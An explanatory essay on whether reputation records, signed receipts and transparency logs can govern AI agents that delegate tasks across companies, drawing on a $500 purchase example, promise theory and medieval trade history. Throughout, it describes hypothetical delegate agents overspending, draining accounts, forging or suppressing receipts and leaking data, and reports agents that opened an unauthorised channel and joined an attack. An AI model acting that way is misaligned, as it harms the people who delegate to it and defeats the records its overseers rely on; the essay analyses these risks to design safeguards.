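# Reputation records as a substitute for central enforcement when AI agents delegate to one another

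## What does it mean for a track record to replace an enforcer?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model plans a task, acts through software tools, observes the result and repeats the cycle until it finishes. Agents can hand parts of their work to other agents, including those of other companies. A reputation system records how each agent behaved in earlier dealings, and other agents consult that record before they entrust it with a task, money or access to data. A company can program its own agents and block their actions, but it can do neither to a supplier's agent, so it may have nothing better to rely on than a record of that agent's past conduct.

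In the early Middle Ages, before large states could enforce contracts, reputation was the main thing that kept European merchants honest with one another, as Bakos and Dellarocas recount in *Cooperation Without Enforcement* (2002). The auction site eBay later revived the practice with ratings that buyers and sellers gave each other after a sale. It is an open question whether reputation can also keep AI agents honest with one another, and people who have thought hard about it disagree.

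### The $500 purchase

Suppose a company needs extra computing power for one evening. Its agent, A, authorises agent B, which another company runs, to spend up to $500 on it before midnight. The example comes from Phil Windley, who has long written about online identity and reputation. His *Agentic AI and Dynamic Authorization* (2026) draws together a series of essays he wrote on controlling what agents may do.

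A is the *delegator*, the agent that hands over a task or authority, and B is the *delegate*, the agent that receives it. Each belongs to a *domain*, the set of systems that one organisation controls. A's company can rewrite A's instructions, read its logs and cut off its access to the company's bank account, but it has no such power over B.

An *enforcement point* is the system that actually allows or blocks an action. If B tries to buy $600 worth of computing time, software will either allow or block the payment, and it matters a great deal who runs that software. B carries a *credential*, which is a signed statement of what a delegate may do, within which limits and until when. Windley's example names A as issuer and B as holder, authorizes B to buy computing time, and sets a ceiling of 500, an expiry one second before midnight and a purpose (temporary capacity). The signature proves that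 A granted this authority but does not prevent B from exceeding it.

Afterwards A may get a *receipt*, a signed record that an action, decision or payment took place. The seller's receipt might show that B paid $480 at 9.40 pm, but not that the machines were useful to A. B's *reputation* is the recorded history of its conduct, or a score computed from that history, which others use to predict what it will do. *Trust* is A's decision about how much to rely on B for this job.

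That leaves *exposure*, the most a delegator can lose if the delegate behaves as badly as it can. A's exposure here is $500 only if some system outside B's control blocks spending above that amount. If A gave B a payment key to an account holding $20,000, and the $500 ceiling exists only in the credential and in B's own software, A's exposure is $20,000. If the payment company enforces the ceiling, A has a *hard limit*, a restriction that holds whatever the delegate intends, and its exposure drops to $500. B could still spend that $500 on computing for its own use.

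### Inside one domain, and across two

The trouble starts when agents delegate across company boundaries, which is easiest to see by first looking at delegation within one company. *Delegation as Data* (Windley, 2026) describes a demonstration using OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and Cedar, a language for writing access rules. The main agent delegates part of its work to a helper that has less power than it does. Before starting the helper, the main agent writes a delegation record that lists the permitted actions and any further restrictions, such as which files the helper may touch and when its authority expires.

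From then on an enforcement point intercepts everything the helper tries to do. It looks up the delegation record, checks that the record has not expired and confirms that the action is on the list. Then it passes the request, together with the details of the delegation, to a decision engine that applies the same fixed rules every time. The helper's prompt and reasoning make no difference to the answer. (The demonstration leaves open whether the main agent *should* have granted a given power. It only makes sure that the helper stays inside whatever it got.)

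If A had given the $500 errand to a helper of its own under rules like these, the $600 purchase would have failed before any money moved. A would not need the helper's track record to guard against overspending. The record might still matter as a sign of competence, since a helper can waste $500 without breaking a rule.

The software that checks B's purchases belongs to B's company. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes this as the point where an organisation's "unilateral reach" ends. The report sorts deployments by how much common governance binds the agents. At one end, a single organisation governs every agent. Further out, several organisations accept shared rules, as the members of a marketplace do. The open internet is further out still, with no central authority and distrust as the default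 between strangers. If A and B belong to the same marketplace, its operator may be able to punish B, but they may well have no operator in common.

AI agents don't delegate to one another very often yet. Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of Australian and other industry representatives for a snapshot of mid-2026. They found that companies rarely connected agents to one another by design, and that the agents facing outsiders mostly had narrow jobs and strict guardrails. The infrastructure is further along than its use. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, point to x402, a payment protocol launched in May 2025 that software can already use to buy data or computation for itself.

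### Windley's six steps

Windley's proposal for the cross-company case is a loop. Applied to the $500 purchase, it runs as follows.

1. **B promises bounded behaviour.** Before it receives any authority, B sends A a signed statement of how it will treat a spending limit. Windley's specimen commits B to a definite rule, which is to refuse any purchase that would take total spending over the limit. It also lists the facts B's software needs in order to apply the rule (the ceiling, the currency, the expiry, the amount spent so far) and names the system that will apply it, which is B's own.
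2. **A weighs the promise against its memory.** A looks up its past dealings with B. If B has kept similar promises before, A may find this one credible.
3. **A issues a credential.** Because B has spelled out the facts its rule needs, A can write the credential in terms that B's software is able to act on.
4. **B acts.** B buys the computing power from a third company. Its software reads the limit from the credential, and the seller can inspect the same credential as evidence that B is buying on A's behalf.
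5. **A observes the outcome.** The evidence may be a signal from the seller's system or a receipt.
6. **A updates its record.** If B bought suitable machines for $480, A might offer a larger sum next time. If B overspent, A can lower the limit or stop dealing with it.

In this scheme, policies are the rules that each company's software enforces on its own agents, without exception or judgement. Promises are statements of those rules to the other side, so that two companies with separate systems can form the same expectation about what B will do. Reputation is the record of whether B did it. Windley thinks all three are necessary. Without promises, A would hand over a credential with no shared understanding of how B will use it, and if there were no reputation, A would have to treat every delegation as the first.

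He warns that reputation on its own, without boundaries, turns governance into little more than hindsight. Suppose B makes forty honest purchases, then empties the $20,000 account on the forty-first. B's record was accurate throughout, but it showed the loss only after the money was gone. A will not deal with B again, which is a real penalty, but it comes after the loss and does not recover the money.

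The boundaries Windley relies on at step four are B's policies, running on B's machines. A cannot inspect them and has only B's signed statement that they exist, and B's company can switch them off. If B's company wants to keep its promise, the boundaries protect A quite well against B's mistakes, such as a planning error that would have ordered ten times too many machines, but they do nothing against a company that has decided to cheat. Windley accepts something close to this when he says that the arrangement manages risk and does not rule out fraud or deliberate deception. To protect A from a dishonest B, somebody else has to enforce the boundary, for example a seller that refuses orders above the ceiling in the credential.

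### Whose record, and whose decision

Windley wants each agent to keep its own memory and draw its own conclusions, with no central score, so two delegators may rightly disagree about B. The drawback is that A has no information about a delegate it has never used.

Chard, Ellerm and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web*, argue for pooling instead. They distinguish an agent's private memory from an organisation's memory and a whole community's, and they have built a service, Cairn, for community memory. An agent checks what others have reported about a tool or another agent, uses it, and then submits its own rating. They reason that a single observer cannot corroborate its own reports, and that without pooling every agent has to learn the same lessons for itself. But an agent that consults a pool is relying on testimony from raters it does not know, some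 of whom may be lying. A private memory contains less evidence, but A knows where it came from. Both kinds of record count as reputation, but the difference between them greatly affects how much pressure a record can put on B.

Whichever kind A uses, it still has to decide whether to delegate. *Trust and Reputation Systems* (Jøsang, 2007) distinguishes reputation from trust by noting that one can trust somebody because of a good reputation or despite a bad one. In the second case, private knowledge has outweighed the public record. The paper also separates an estimate of reliability from a decision to depend on something. People in a fire drill who see a worn old rope will refuse to climb down it from the third floor, but the same people may well use it in a real fire. Their estimate of the rope's reliability is the same in both cases, but refusing to use it is more dangerous in a real fire.

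The same record of agent B's conduct might justify agent A handing over $500 but not $50,000, and it might justify the $500 only when a job is about to fail. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, similarly distinguishes reputation, which is an agent's public, verifiable history, from trust, which is a private threshold that each delegator sets according to the task. An agent with an excellent history can therefore still fall short for a high-stakes job. Jøsang, citing Falcone and Castelfranchi, adds that the possible damage can be so great that a sensible agent declines however small the chance of failure. No record can answer that objection, because a record changes A's estimate of the chance of failure but not how much A could lose.

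### Two claims

People who say reputation can govern dealings between agents may mean either of two things, and evidence for one often doesn't support the other.

The strong claim is that records can *replace* enforcement. A could give B the payment key with no spending cap, and with no court or marketplace operator to enforce the deal, because B would lose more in future business than it could gain by stealing. May made an early version of this claim in *The Crypto Anarchist Manifesto*, written in 1988. He predicted that people would trade online without ever learning each other's legal names, and that reputations would matter far more than credit ratings did then. Bakos and Dellarocas make an economic argument. Citing work by Milgrom, North and Weingast, they explain that state courts displaced merchants' reputations largely because information about a trader's record was slow, costly and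 full of errors. Computers have made this information very cheap but have reduced the cost of lawsuits much less, so reputation could regain its advantage. Under certain conditions in their model, reputation produces a larger total gain for buyers and sellers than litigation does. The model assumes that every buyer leaves truthful feedback, which they think small refundable fees could bring about, but this is a strong assumption for a market full of anonymous software.

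The weak claim is that records can only *supplement* enforcement. Something else caps the loss, and the record helps A choose among delegates and decide how high to set the cap. Windley takes this position, as do Tomašev and colleagues for the most part. They would place agents with little standing under transaction caps and compulsory oversight, and let agents with a strong reputation operate with minimal intervention. Once an agent's reputation frees it from the caps, however, its record is most of what still restrains it, and the weak claim starts to turn into the strong one.

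Some critics think even the weak claim is too strong. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) point out in *Dissociative Identity* that reputation both informs others about an agent and punishes the agent by depriving it of future work. Both functions depend on there being a stable agent behind the name. An AI agent is made up of a model, a prompt, tools and a memory, and its operator can quickly replace any of them while keeping the same name and score. The record may then describe an agent that no longer exists, and the punishment may fall on software that has no stake in avoiding it. Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation is "structurally inapplicable" to such agents and that constraints have to be in place beforehand.

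The $500 case suggests a partial reply. B may not mind losing A's business, but the company that runs B presumably does, and that company decides whether B's spending rule stays switched on. This works only if the company cannot escape the loss by relaunching the same software under a new name. That condition is central to Gatta and colleagues' economic model. They find that reputation can keep an agent honest, even without direct legal enforcement, when it is hard to come back and a good record takes a long time to rebuild. Reputation becomes less effective, and may fail altogether, when a new identity is easy to get and credibility returns quickly.

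## Why not rely on one central enforcer?

There are five reasons, some much stronger than others, to doubt that one central authority could handle all enforcement for everybody's agents. It would have to check credentials, block forbidden actions and punish cheats, whichever companies the agents came from. This may seem simpler than relying on reputation, which can fail if agents can easily get new identities.

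### The five reasons

The delegator gives up the enforcement point when it hands a task to another company's agent, as A did with the $500 purchase. That rules out A as the enforcer, but a seller or a bank can still do it. A can also keep the task in-house. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent may do the work itself or give it to a sub-agent whose abilities it fully knows, which avoids much of the work of negotiating with outsiders and monitoring them.

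No outsider sees all the relevant conduct, either. The seller sees an order and the bank sees a payment, but only B's own machines show whether B compared prices or passed A's data to somebody else. An authority could demand everyone's logs, but companies would resist handing over commercial secrets and could leave things out. This rules out an enforcer that watches everything, but an authority could still wait for a complaint and examine only the disputed deal, as courts do.

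Organisations also differ in their rules, laws and interests, and two companies in a dispute will not readily accept the same judge. Yet rivals do agree on common rules for narrow matters where they all stand to gain. Andrew Shikiar heads the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards. In the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026), he recalls that online shopping took off only after the industry agreed on a shared way to encrypt web traffic, which no single retailer could have supplied.

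A fourth difficulty is that no authority can write rules in advance for every dealing. A spending limit is easy to specify, but a requirement for "machines suited to the job" is not. Tomašev and colleagues note that software can check a mathematical proof automatically, but there is no objective test for whether a logo is compelling. Courts handle vague duties by deciding afterwards whether someone took reasonable care. This is slow and expensive, but it works, so vague duties are mainly a problem for automatic enforcement.

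I think the best reason is that a single enforcer would be a single point of failure and would concentrate power. Biometric Update's *Kantara finds human identity risk models fall short for AI agents* describes how about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have run in isolation set up an unauthorised channel between them. Around 700 then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. One company's controls had failed for hundreds of agents at once, and the failure of a worldwide enforcer would put far more at risk. An enforcer able to shut an agent out of all commerce could also abuse that power by charging heavily for access. Shikiar says that no single company can vouch for every agent's transactions and that none should try. These risks are a reason to have several enforcers, but not necessarily to have none.

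### Promise theory

Windley's loop, in which B promises to respect a limit before A grants it any authority, draws on a more general argument against central control. Mark Burgess, who wrote the data-centre management software CFEngine, proposed *promise theory* in 2004 to describe systems whose parts run themselves. He applies it to AI agents in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents* (2026). Its basic rule is that "No agent may promise anything on behalf of any agent but itself." A can promise to pay B, but cannot promise that B will stay under $500.

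To cooperate, then, one agent must promise some behaviour and the other must promise to accept it. One can influence the other only where the two promises overlap. In Windley's examples, A's credential names a purpose, but B's promise covers only the spending limit, so B could buy computing for itself without breaking its promise.

Burgess contrasts a promise with an *imposition*, an attempt to make another agent comply without arranging it first. He compares this to throwing a ball to someone who isn't expecting it. The receiving agent may ignore the instruction or do something else with it, so it has the final say over the outcome, which Burgess calls the Downstream Principle. The earlier *A static Theory of Promises* (Bergstra and Burgess, 2008) argues that promises are simpler than obligations and reduce uncertainty about agents' behaviour more effectively.

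The theory also gives trust a practical function, which is to save the work of checking. Burgess writes the relation as

ΔV = ½ρv² + risk

Here ΔV is the shortfall in B's trustworthiness as A assesses it, v is how often A checks on B, and ρ is a scaling factor. A must cover the shortfall by checking or by accepting risk. If A accepts no risk and the shortfall quadruples, A checks twice as often. Burgess derives this by analogy with energy in physics, and the units are arbitrary, so it is a way of thinking about monitoring rather than a measured law. His result about chains of delegation is more useful. If every intermediary must give assurances to the others and to the final customer, the number of promises grows with the square of the number of intermediaries. Doubling the chain therefore roughly quadruples the work, and at some point people stop verifying and just trust.

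This does not prove that central enforcement can't work, because the theory assumes the autonomy that an enforcer would take away. B may be free to order $600 of computing time, but if it needs A's bank to pay, the bank can promise A to refuse anything above $500, and then B's intentions hardly matter. Burgess also allows for authority that agents accept voluntarily, as sellers accept a marketplace's rules because they want to sell there.

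I find Burgess's account of responsibility less convincing. He argues that a customer let down by a provider has only its own policy to blame, since it could have arranged a backup. An engineer should probably think this way when planning for breakdowns, but a victim of fraud shouldn't have to. Burgess leaves moral blame to human norms and law.

### What the existing central bodies can enforce

Marketplaces, payment networks, registries and courts already enforce parts of what A would want.

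A marketplace can check who its sellers are and expel the dishonest ones because it controls access to customers. Infosecurity Magazine's *What Amazon's Blocking of Meta's AI Shopping Agent Reveals* describes how Amazon stopped Muse, Meta's shopping agent, from buying on its site. Amazon objected that Meta had never asked for access, that Muse did not identify itself as an agent and that it seemed to store customers' login details. Meta replied that the details went into secure storage that the model never reads. Amazon could act without settling that dispute. This lets marketplaces enforce rules quickly, but it also lets them decide disputes in which they have a stake. They can only enforce rules on their own sites, and even there Amazon's rule was weak because it relies on agents to identify themselves in a line of text.

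For the $500 errand, a payment network has the most useful power because it can refuse the payment. Networks can also change the rules for a whole industry, though this may be slow. According to Shikiar, American card fraud had passed $16 billion by 2014, and only then did the country's industry move to chip cards, years after the rest of the world. Mastercard already runs a service for purchases by AI agents. Judie Rinearson, a payments lawyer quoted in Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*, says that legal protection against fraudulent purchases by agents currently comes from credit card regulations. That protection doesn't cover a delegate that misuses data or pays by another route, and a card network can't tell whether the machines were any good.

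Certificate authorities vouch that a cryptographic key belongs to a particular name, and they can withdraw a certificate. This stops B from posing as somebody else, but a swindler can hold a valid certificate in its own name. A registry of approved agents can also remove an agent for misconduct, provided that somebody reports the misconduct and services check the registry. However, agents are hard to register. John Fiske, who chairs a group on identity risk at the Kantara Initiative, notes that anyone can create an agent without a standard process for issuing credentials, that an agent may exist for only seconds, and that its operator can copy it at scale. He also warns of "identity drift", where an agent's abilities change but its permissions don't. The agent's registry entry can then become outdated, just as a reputation score can.

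Courts are the only bodies here that can take money from a company that refuses to pay. Liability also falls on the company that owns B, so it can't escape a debt by relaunching B under a new name, though it might by using a shell company. But the law of delegation developed around human representatives such as estate agents, and someone still has to produce evidence of what the software did. A lawsuit over $500 between companies in two countries would usually cost more than it could recover, so courts are more useful for large losses.

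### Standards in late 2026

None of these bodies can easily act on a credential it can't read or verify. People have had common protocols for logging in across organisations for years, but Infosecurity Magazine reports that no equivalent for agents has been adopted.

In a webinar on 11 November 2026, Marie Eichholtzer of the World Bank assessed how well existing infrastructure answers the questions a government service must settle before it lets an agent act. Biometric Update reported her assessment in *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*. She rated the infrastructure strong at authenticating the person who approves an action, partial at establishing whom the agent acts for, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. She listed confirming that a specific action falls within the agent's authority as "to be built". A would want a seller to run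 this last check on B.

In February, the US federal standards agency NIST was still asking basic questions in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), such as whether an agent's identity should be tied to particular hardware, software or organisational boundaries, and how anyone would enforce that. It received more than 600 responses. On 27 October, it published ten principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, with minimal and revocable access and a log that it cannot alter. NIST concedes that today's standards and technology do not fully meet all ten principles. The programme for a talk on 10 November, Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards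 for Agent Identity* (2026), still described the agency's demonstration project as planned.

The internet's own standards bodies are at a similar stage. OAuth is the standard that lets an application read your calendar without learning your password. In *OAuth Is Asking What Authorization Needs to Become*, Flanagan (2026) cautions that the working group's discussion of a proposal doesn't amount to accepting it. Flanagan (2026) reports in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* that identifying agents was still a recurring problem at the Internet Engineering Task Force's San Francisco meeting. No single body writes the rules, either. In *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*, Flanagan (2026) names eight organisations working on different parts of the problem, with less duplication than one might expect. Finished standards would help a great deal, but they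 only define how software expresses and checks a limit, so somebody would still have to run the software that refuses a purchase.

### The Maghribi traders

Medieval merchants had a similar problem, and economists often cite them as proof that reputation can solve it. The Maghribis, Jewish traders in the eleventh-century Muslim Mediterranean, sent goods to overseas agents who could steal them or lie about the sale price. *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (Greif, 1989) argues from the traders' surviving papers that a "coalition" kept these agents honest, because news of misconduct travelled by letter and an agent who cheated one merchant lost the business of the others.

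Greif (2012), in *The Maghribi traders*, explains why even merchants whom the agent never cheated join in the punishment. If everyone expects that nobody will hire a known cheat, the cheat has little future business to protect, so he is more likely to cheat his next employer than an agent with a clean record would be. Each merchant therefore avoids him out of self-interest, as everyone expected, and nobody has to organise the boycott.

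Greif's best-known example is Abūn ben Sadaqa of Jerusalem, who was accused of embezzling a Maghribi trader's money. Abūn complained that a correspondent was ashamed to receive his letters and that nobody in those lands would go into business with him. Greif quotes the historian Jessica Goldberg, who says that Abūn cleared his name but afterwards had little success in maintaining or extending his network. The penalty was evidently severe, and it seems to have continued after he was cleared.

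Edwards and Ogilvie, in *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital*, reject this reading. They contend that none of Greif's examples shows that a coalition existed, and that the traders used the legal system to enforce agreements with their agents. They acknowledge that some traders formed a network of trusted associates, but alongside the law. In Abūn's case, they cite a mention of a "court". Greif replies that the original word, *majlis*, meant any place where people gathered. He also finds in his critics' own references only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts and none in Muslim ones.

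Greif's reply on the individual documents seems stronger to me, but the counts are less decisive. The papers come from the storeroom of a synagogue in Fustat, Egypt, where people deposited them unsystematically, and only 26 of the 818 traders' documents in the main collection are court documents. Letters between merchants will show more gossip than litigation, and Edwards and Ogilvie argue that this bias makes it impossible to measure how much the law mattered. The two sides also disagree less than their tone suggests. According to Greif's timeline, *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders*, his critics called the legal system the main enforcement mechanism in 2008, but by 2012 they held that the evidence could not settle its relative importance. Greif accepts that courts publicised misconduct, registered agreements and settled some debts. *Contract Governance in Small-World Networks* (Bernstein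 2019), a later study of over 200 letters, concludes that tight clusters of traders with bridges between them could have supported trade with little or no use of public courts.

Even on Greif's account, the Maghribis are an imperfect model for AI agents. He finds that Muslims made up less than 2 percent of the agents they used, and historians can recognise members of the group by their names, birthplaces and relatives. A disgraced trader could not easily start again under a new identity.

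### The law merchant

In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) study the harder case of trade between strangers. Their setting is the Champagne fairs of twelfth- and thirteenth-century Europe, where a merchant could sell poor goods and never return. In their model, no two traders meet twice. If traders know nothing of each other's past, all of them cheat. Telling every trader how all the others have behaved would restore honesty, but it would be too expensive.

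A private judge solves the problem with much less information. Before a deal, each trader pays a small fee to ask whether the other has any unpaid judgments. If one then cheats, the victim can complain only if he asked beforehand, which gives traders a reason to keep asking. The judge can award damages but cannot collect them. He records any award that the cheat leaves unpaid, and later traders who ask will refuse to deal honestly with that person.

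Why would a cheat ever pay? In one of the paper's examples an honest deal earns each side 1 and cheating earns 7. Paying the damages costs the cheat 6, so he ends up with 1, the same as if he had been honest. If he refuses to pay, he loses his later honest deals, each worth two-thirds after the judge's fee. Suppose each deal counts for 90 percent as much as the one before it. His future deals are then worth 6 in total, just enough to make him pay. At 80 percent they would be worth about 2.7, and he would keep the money. The general condition is

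(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)]

where Q is the fee for asking, δ the weight of each deal relative to the previous one, J the damages, f(J) what paying them costs the cheat, α the takings from cheating and C the victim's cost of complaining. Damages must be large enough to cancel the gain from cheating and to make a complaint worthwhile, but small enough that the cheat would sooner pay than give up trading.

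The judge keeps the records centrally and leaves punishment to the traders. He still has some of the power that makes a single enforcer dangerous, because he could threaten to damage honest traders' reputations unless they bribe him. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some threats of this kind, partly because a judge values his own reputation, but they don't claim to have covered them all.

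The model is weaker as history than Greif's. In *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, Edwards and Ogilvie (2011) show that the counts of Champagne ran four tiers of public courts. By the 1260s the counts' fair-wardens could fine, confiscate and imprison. Merchants could also take cases to town or church courts, and Edwards and Ogilvie think this competition encouraged fair judgments. They attribute both the rise and the decline of the fairs largely to the public authorities' policies.

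Yet the counts could not compel people everywhere. In 1242–3, men from Piacenza kidnapped and robbed merchants in Italy who were on their way to the fairs. The count wrote to the city's authorities and threatened to ban all Piacenzan merchants unless the victims got compensation. A ruler with courts and prisons at home had to rely on refusing to trade when the offenders were far away.

No single enforcer can do everything A needs, but the fairs flourished with several central institutions, and A would be foolish to do without them. A payment network can cap B's spending at $500, a registry can identify the company responsible for B, and a court can pursue that company if the loss is large enough. None of them is likely to notice that B bought slow machines from a friend's firm at twice the going rate. To catch that, A has to check what it got for its money and remember who did the buying.

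## What does a receipt prove about what an agent did?

A receipt can prove that the holder of a certain key signed a certain statement, and that nobody has changed the statement since. The statement may still be false. B's company could sign a valid receipt for machines that B never bought. So before A updates its record of B, it needs to know who signed each receipt and what that signer could have seen.

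### Inside a receipt

Receipts rely on two pieces of cryptography. A *hash* is a short fingerprint of a file. Anyone with the file can recompute the hash, and changing a single character in the file produces a completely different hash. A *digital signature* is a code that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone can check with the matching public key.

*Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) sets out a format for recording whether software allowed an agent's request. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) describes a record that a user signs before the agent does anything. Both are individual Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone may submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force, and neither is an adopted standard. Farley's current version is 03, dated 29 August 2026. Nelson's is 10, dated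 13 June 2026, and it expires on 15 December unless a new version replaces it.

If B's company used Farley's format for the $480 purchase, the receipt would contain:

- the issuer, meaning the company or system that signs, identified by its key
- the time of issue, according to the issuer's own clock
- the policy result, which is "allow", "deny", "rate limit" or "require approval"
- optionally, a hash of the rule files behind that result
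- optionally, a hash of the order or of the seller's reply, whose full text stays out of the receipt
- optionally, a hash of the issuer's previous receipt
- a signature over everything above

The hash of the rule files is useful only if B's company also publishes the files. A can then recompute the hash and confirm that the receipt refers to a rule against exceeding the spending limit. Even then, A has only the company's signature as evidence that its software applied the rule.

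A also needs to get B's public key from an independent source, such as the company's website. Otherwise, a forger could write a false receipt, sign it with a new key and enclose that key for checking. Farley's draft, *Acta Signed Receipts* (2026), calls such a signature worse than none because it gives false assurance.

Nelson's "delegation receipt" is closer to a credential. In the $500 case, someone at A's company would sign a list of permitted and forbidden actions, a time window and a hash of the instructions B's company has given B. B could start only after a public log had timestamped the document. Before each action, B's software would check the signature, the time and the list, among other things. It would also hash B's current instructions. If B's company had rewritten them since the signing, the hashes would differ and the software would refuse to act.

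This should catch an honest company that updates its agent and forgets to ask permission again. It is weaker against a dishonest one, because the checking software receives the "current instructions" as an input. B's company could give it the old instructions while B works from new ones. Nelson acknowledges that a compromised system can also ask for the check, get a "yes" and then ignore the limits.

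### The log, and the last receipt

Receipts form a chain when each one includes the hash of the one before it. Suppose B's company holds 41 receipts, and the last records the purchase that emptied A's account. If the company deletes number 20, the hash in number 21 no longer matches the receipt before it, and A can see the gap. But if the company deletes number 41, the other 40 still verify. Farley points out that the most recent receipt is usually the one an operator would most like to hide.

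To prevent this, the company has to deposit the number of receipts and the hash of the latest one somewhere it cannot rewrite, such as a public *transparency log*. Entries can be added to the log but not changed or removed, and independent witnesses periodically sign its state, which makes it hard for the log's operator to show different histories to different people.

The log also provides a more trustworthy time than the one written in the receipt. In *Notarized Agents*, Figuera (2026) considers a thief who steals a company's signing key and backdates receipts to before the theft. The thief can write any time in the receipt but cannot change when it reached the log, so Figuera uses the log's time to decide whether the key was still valid. The log does not help with receipts that never reached it.

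### Four kinds of evidence

A needs separate evidence to establish whether B had permission, what B did, what it paid and whether the result was any good.

| Evidence | In the $500 purchase | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of authorisation | A's signed credential, or an "allow" receipt from B's software | B had permission to spend up to $500 before midnight | Whether B bought anything |
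| Proof of action | The seller's signed record of an order for twenty machines | The seller received this order under A's credential | Whether the machines worked, and what else B did |
| Proof of payment | The bank's record of a $480 transfer | The money went to this seller | What it bought, and whether B got a kickback |
| Judgement of quality | A's own test of the machines | Whether they finished the job in time | Whether B could have found a better deal |

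A receipt for permission is easily mistaken for a receipt for a completed action. Farley includes a specimen receipt for cloud computing that gives an amount of $99.50, the currency, the category and the word "allow". It looks like a bill, but it records only that the spending was within the authorised limits. It deliberately leaves out the buyer's name, the agent's identity and the chain of delegation. Because the purchase could still have failed after the receipt was issued, Farley wants a separate receipt once the action has finished, and warns reviewers against treating permission as proof that something happened.

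*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents while they run, instead requires a single receipt to contain the request, the decision, any human approval and the execution result. This is more convenient for A, but the same party signs all of it, so a dishonest signer can invent the result along with the rest. In Figuera's format, the result is also limited to "success", "error" or "denied", so an order for twenty useless machines would count as a success if it went through.

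Somebody has to judge the quality of the work. Tomašev and colleagues propose that the delegator, A, sign a statement that B completed a given task on a given date to a given specification. The statement then joins B's permanent record and can trigger the release of B's payment from escrow. The signature protects A's opinion from tampering, but the opinion is only as precise as the specification. "Twenty machines with at least 64 gigabytes of memory" gives A something to check, unlike "machines suited to the job".

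### What the receipts miss

The most obvious gap is that the delegate may be the only signer. A buggy or hijacked agent may write a false log with the same software that misbehaved, and its operator may rewrite the log before anyone else sees it. Most of the existing receipt systems that Figuera compared put the signing key with the agent, its platform or a gateway that the operator runs. Such receipts still have some value. If B's company signs a claim that it bought twenty machines when it bought only ten, A can prove that the company lied, but only after getting evidence of the sale from the seller.

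A also can't learn from receipts about acts that produced none. Figuera calls this the suppression attack and doesn't claim to solve it. How much it matters depends on whether the act leaves some other trace. If B secretly spends another $200 from A's account, A can notice that the bank balance is $200 lower than the receipts imply. But if B copies A's customer list and sends it to a competitor, A still has the list and all the totals match. A complete-looking set of receipts is therefore much better evidence about money than about data.

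Some results are impossible to judge even afterwards. A can see that the machines finished the job, but not whether B made a serious effort to find cheaper ones. If A had paid B for legal advice, A might not know enough to tell whether the advice was good. Economists call services like these credence goods. A satisfied customer's report about them may reflect B's manner more than the quality of its work.

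Other results can be observed, but much too late. Suppose B sets up the machines with a weak password and an attacker finds it six months later. If B does one job a week for A and repeats the mistake each time, A will have recorded about 26 successes before it learns of the first failure. It may well have raised B's spending limit by then.

Good records help once the harm appears, because A can search the log for jobs that used the same settings and correct its entries. To do this, A must be able to verify old receipts, which Farley treats differently from checking a live permission. A seller deciding whether B may act tonight should generally reject a receipt more than 24 hours old, but an investigator shouldn't reject one because of its age. The investigator may also need to show that the signing key was valid when the receipt was signed, which is another reason to have an independent timestamp.

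### When B hires C

Suppose A asks B for twenty machines with graphics chips. B passes the task to C, an agent at a third company, but asks only for twenty machines. C orders twenty ordinary ones for $480. C did what B asked, and the purchase stayed within the limit. Every receipt may be valid, but A has machines it can't use and may not know that C exists.

*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) notes that existing authorisation tools assume a single trust domain and few hand-offs. Nelson's draft does better at tracing permission. When B delegates to C, it issues a sub-receipt that points back to B's own receipt, and C's permissions must be strictly narrower than B's. B could, for example, limit C to one seller. By default the chain stops after three hand-offs. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) likewise proposes a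 signed receipt for each hop of a delegated access token. These schemes could show that C was involved and had authority to buy, but they would not show that B dropped the graphics chips from the order.

To find where a requirement was lost, A needs a record of what each party asked the next one to do. *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions* (Mih, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, would have both companies sign at every hop. Comparing the signed records would show that A's request to B mentioned graphics chips and B's request to C did not. However, an outsider could not yet reconstruct the whole path, because the draft leaves the necessary links to a future version. B may also want to hide its dealings with C for commercial reasons, such as keeping its margin private. And if A had asked only for suitable machines, the comparison might not show where the mistake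 was made.

Tomašev and colleagues avoid much of this difficulty by making every agent answerable for all the work it accepted, even if a subcontractor failed. If C fails, A marks B down, and B can take the matter up with C. This rule is sensible for A, which chose B but not C, and it gives B a reason to check C's work. But it makes B's record harder to interpret, because the record combines B's mistakes with those of its subcontractors. If B replaces C with a competent agent, the old record will make B look worse than it now is. C may also have let down a dozen delegates like B without A hearing of it.

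### Better evidence, and what it costs

The simplest improvement is to have the seller sign the receipt. In Sello, Figuera's proposed protocol, A's credential would include a public key for encrypting messages to A. The seller checks the credential, signs a receipt for B's order, encrypts it with A's key and publishes it in a public log. A finds the receipt, decrypts it and checks the seller's signature. B never holds the seller's key, so it can't forge the receipt. B also can't substitute its own encryption key, because that would break the signature on the credential.

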